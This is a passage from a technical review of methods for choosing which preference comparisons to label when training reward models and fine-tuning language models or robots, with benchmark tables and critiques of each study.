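This is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Consider three questions with estimated gaps of 3 ± 2, 0.2 ± 0.5 and 0.5 ± 1.5. Choosing by uncertainty alone selects the first, although its direction is already clear. Choosing the smallest estimated gap selects the second. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the questions −1, 0.3 and 1, so it selects the third. The rule also avoids volume removal's problem with identical responses: both m and D are zero for them, so any question whose direction is still uncertain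 scores higher.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose each question tests one of d features, and all the weights are 1 except for a single small weight, ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε² of them before the sign of the small weight is clear. Their rule stops testing a feature once the sign of its weight is settled, so it needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 questions and theirs needs 200.

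They also prove a more general guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm, which chooses each round of questions before receiving that round's answers. The algorithm must repeat all its questions at the end because the confidence bounds hold only for questions chosen without regard to the answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model trained on the questions it chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with five other selection methods, including random and D-optimal selection. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little towards the end, which they attribute to it not using the answers. Choosing the questions whose predicted answers were closest to 50-50 did poorly early but improved more towards the end.

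They then had each reward model choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured their rule over all five alternatives. However, the gain over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals included zero.

An artificial test with 100 questions and 15 features shows how redundancy can hurt batch selection. The ψ vectors of the 40 hardest questions were short and all lay in one plane, so they covered only two of the 15 dimensions. The method that picks the closest calls concentrated on these 40 questions and left many of the easy ones unsettled. It performed far worse than every other method, including random selection.

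The rule for real data has no explicit safeguard against such crowding within a batch, since Zhao and Jun define it for one question at a time and don't describe a correction for the other 49. A correction seems possible because the width D depends on the ψ vectors already chosen and, apart from the factor p(1 − p), not on the answers. After each choice, the computer could add that question to M, recalculate the widths and choose the next one. This would lower the scores of near-copies before anyone answered a question. The rule would then become step-by-step greedy selection, but the effect of this change on real data is untested.

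### Robot movements that are easy to compare

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error using rewards from a neural network, while the network learns from comparisons between short segments of the robot's movements. The pool of candidate questions keeps changing because the robot's behaviour does. The program pauses at intervals to ask a batch of questions and update the network.

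*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses these questions by how easy they are to compare. Earlier methods look for disagreement in an ensemble or for unusual states, and may pick a segment in which the robot arm hardly moves. SENIOR samples pairs of segments at random, keeps the 30% with the most motion, and from these picks the pairs whose main directions of motion differ most. This favors variety within each pair, but two pairs in the same batch can still be nearly identical.

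The measure of direction has a flaw similar to the mirror-image problem in clustering. Ni and colleagues use principal component analysis to find each segment's main axis of motion, then take the dot product of the two segments' axes, where a low value means different directions. But an axis has no natural sign, because it can point either way along the same line. Two identical movements can therefore score −1, the lowest possible value, if the software gives their axes opposite signs. Pointing each axis from the start of the segment to its end would fix this.

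In six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, the better version of SENIOR reached an average success rate of 97%, compared with 70% for the best alternative. On one task it needed about 250 answers to come close to perfect success, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Part of the gain comes from a bonus that leads the robot to explore states people seem to like. When Ni and colleagues removed either the bonus or the selection rule, the results got worse but were still better than those of the method they had built on, so the selection rule also contributes.

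But the experiment can't test the rule's main purpose, which is to reduce human mistakes. A program answered all the questions by checking which segment earned more of the task's true reward, so no pair was hard to compare. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success dropped sharply, so a rule that did reduce human mistakes could help more than these figures suggest.

### Clustering responses that a model has already scored

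Clustering is also used to choose what a language model trains on, which is a different task from choosing what to ask. In *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 32 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, rather than a person, scores them all. Training on all 32 would take too much memory, so the program keeps the highest-scoring response as a good example and selects a few others as bad ones. Training then makes the good response more likely and the bad ones less likely.

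One way to select the bad examples is a weighted version of the k-medoids problem. The program looks for the set S that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ min { distance between i and j : j in S }

where wᵢ = exp(r̄ − rᵢ), rᵢ is the score of response i and r̄ is the average score. The weights here have nothing to do with the weight vector of a reward function. The distances are between the embeddings of single responses, not between questions. The reasoning is that pushing down the probability of one response also pushes down the probability of similar ones, so every poor response should be close to a selected one. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the worst possible response weighs only e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the best possible one, and the distances have a large influence on the result.

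Gupta and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules. One takes the lowest-scoring responses. The other clusters the responses with k-means and takes the lowest-scoring response in each cluster, much like choosing the best question from each cluster instead of the medoid. The table also includes SimPO, an existing method that trains on only the best and worst response. The language model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

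| Bad examples | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| Lowest scores | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Lowest score in each cluster | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Weighted k-medoids | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for response length. Both rules that spread the examples out scored higher than taking the lowest scores, by 1.6 and 0.8 points. With 805 test questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing every version on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but these differences could still be due to chance. Clustering's four-point lead on Arena-Hard is better evidence for diversity. The largest gain on AlpacaEval comes from switching from SimPO to taking the lowest scores, which changes the number of bad examples and the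 training formula but adds no clustering.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the weighted k-medoids set gives the highest expected reward if probabilities fall together in the way they assume, but simple clustering beat weighted k-medoids on all three tests. If the difference is real, the assumption is probably only a rough description of the training.

### The most uncertain pairs are not the best training data

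*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs of responses before labelling them. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each write a response, which gives 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model predicts each response's quality and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks one pair per prompt, and a large language model, standing in for human annotators, judges which response is better. After each batch of prompts, the ensemble trains on all the judgements so far.

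They used the resulting data to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and uses the comparisons to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The table shows each model's gain over the untrained starting point, measured by the average over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and by the RewardBench 2 score for the reward model.

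| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
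| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest of these rules to choosing questions by uncertainty. It beat random pairs by 0.019 for the reward model, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant, and was clearly worse than random for fine-tuning. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality, and they did well on both measures. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these two rules gave a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the complete dataset.

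These results show that a rule that maximises information about preferences can be a poor way to collect data for fine-tuning, although the two aims coincide for a robot with a linear reward. If every network in the ensemble gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, the answer provides no mutual information, because the networks already agree. The same pair can still be excellent training data for DPO, which learns from one response what to write and from the other what to avoid. A large reward gap between the responses also makes the label more reliable, just as a long ψ makes a person's answer more consistent.

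Diversity still matters, especially for the reward model. DeltaQwen always compares the same two models and needs no judge. It gave the best fine-tuned model, but its reward model was far worse than one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety and think that random pairs do well for reward models because they are diverse. Their own rules take one pair per prompt, which provides some variety by preventing a batch from filling up with pairs about the same prompt. They leave explicit diversity constraints, and the choice of which prompts to label, to later work.

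Also, the rule saves labels rather than computation. Thirty models have to answer every prompt before it can pick a pair, which is worthwhile only if labels are the main expense.

### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the responses itself, so the candidates change as it learns. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Other models, from small reward models to GPT-5, supplied the labels.

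Their selection rule first takes the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. They repeated each setting with three random seeds and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge that they report, and active selection in the other 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection.

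Active selection also took about 20.2 times as long per cycle of selecting and training, at 180.93 seconds compared with 8.95 for random pairs. This ratio applies only when labels arrive almost instantly. If a cycle needed 64 labels, the size of a training batch, and one person took ten seconds over each, labelling would add 640 seconds to both methods. Active selection would then take only about a quarter longer, and a modest saving in labels could make up for the extra time.

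Active selection helped most clearly by preventing collapse, in which a model loses general ability while its win rate stays high. In one run with random pairs, Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models, gave empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, although the judge still preferred it more than 70% of the time. On the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection barely lowered it. With the other two judges, its score rose slightly under both methods.

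This benefit was not consistent. Average losses exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection, all three on the instruction-following task. These cases typically had an average loss of about 9.5 points and a standard deviation of about 16, as would happen if one of three runs collapsed and the other two were unharmed. The comparison therefore depends on a few runs.

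The negative result is broadly consistent with the positive ones. Oh and colleagues' rule ranks prompts and pairs by their scores and has no term for diversity, so it is a form of top-k selection. Melo and colleagues also found that top-k selection was no better than random on Reddit, and saw a gain there only after they spread out the prompts. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to beat because they provide diversity with almost no computation. Melikidze and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward models.

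BAL-PM's score measures disagreement about which response people prefer, whereas the entropy in Oh and colleagues' rule measures how varied the model's writing is. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the model can reliably tell good poems from bad ones. Their formula also adds up the improbability of every word without dividing by the response's length, so it probably favours prompts that call for long answers.

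The second step looks more like DeltaUCB, which also seeks large gaps and did very well. But Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gaps with networks trained on the judge's answers, and chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, and calculated the gap by comparing that model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy. The model and the copy are identical at the start of training, so every gap is zero and gives no basis for choosing.

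The two studies also measured different outcomes. BAL-PM's saving is in predicting human answers, while Oh and colleagues measured how a model behaved after further training, and better predictions need not lead to better responses. They acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They leave diversity-based selection to future work, including a method that uses gradients to combine diversity with uncertainty. A direct test would keep their training set-up and add BAL-PM's entropy term to the choice of prompts. Updating that term means counting neighbours, so it should add little to the 181 seconds.
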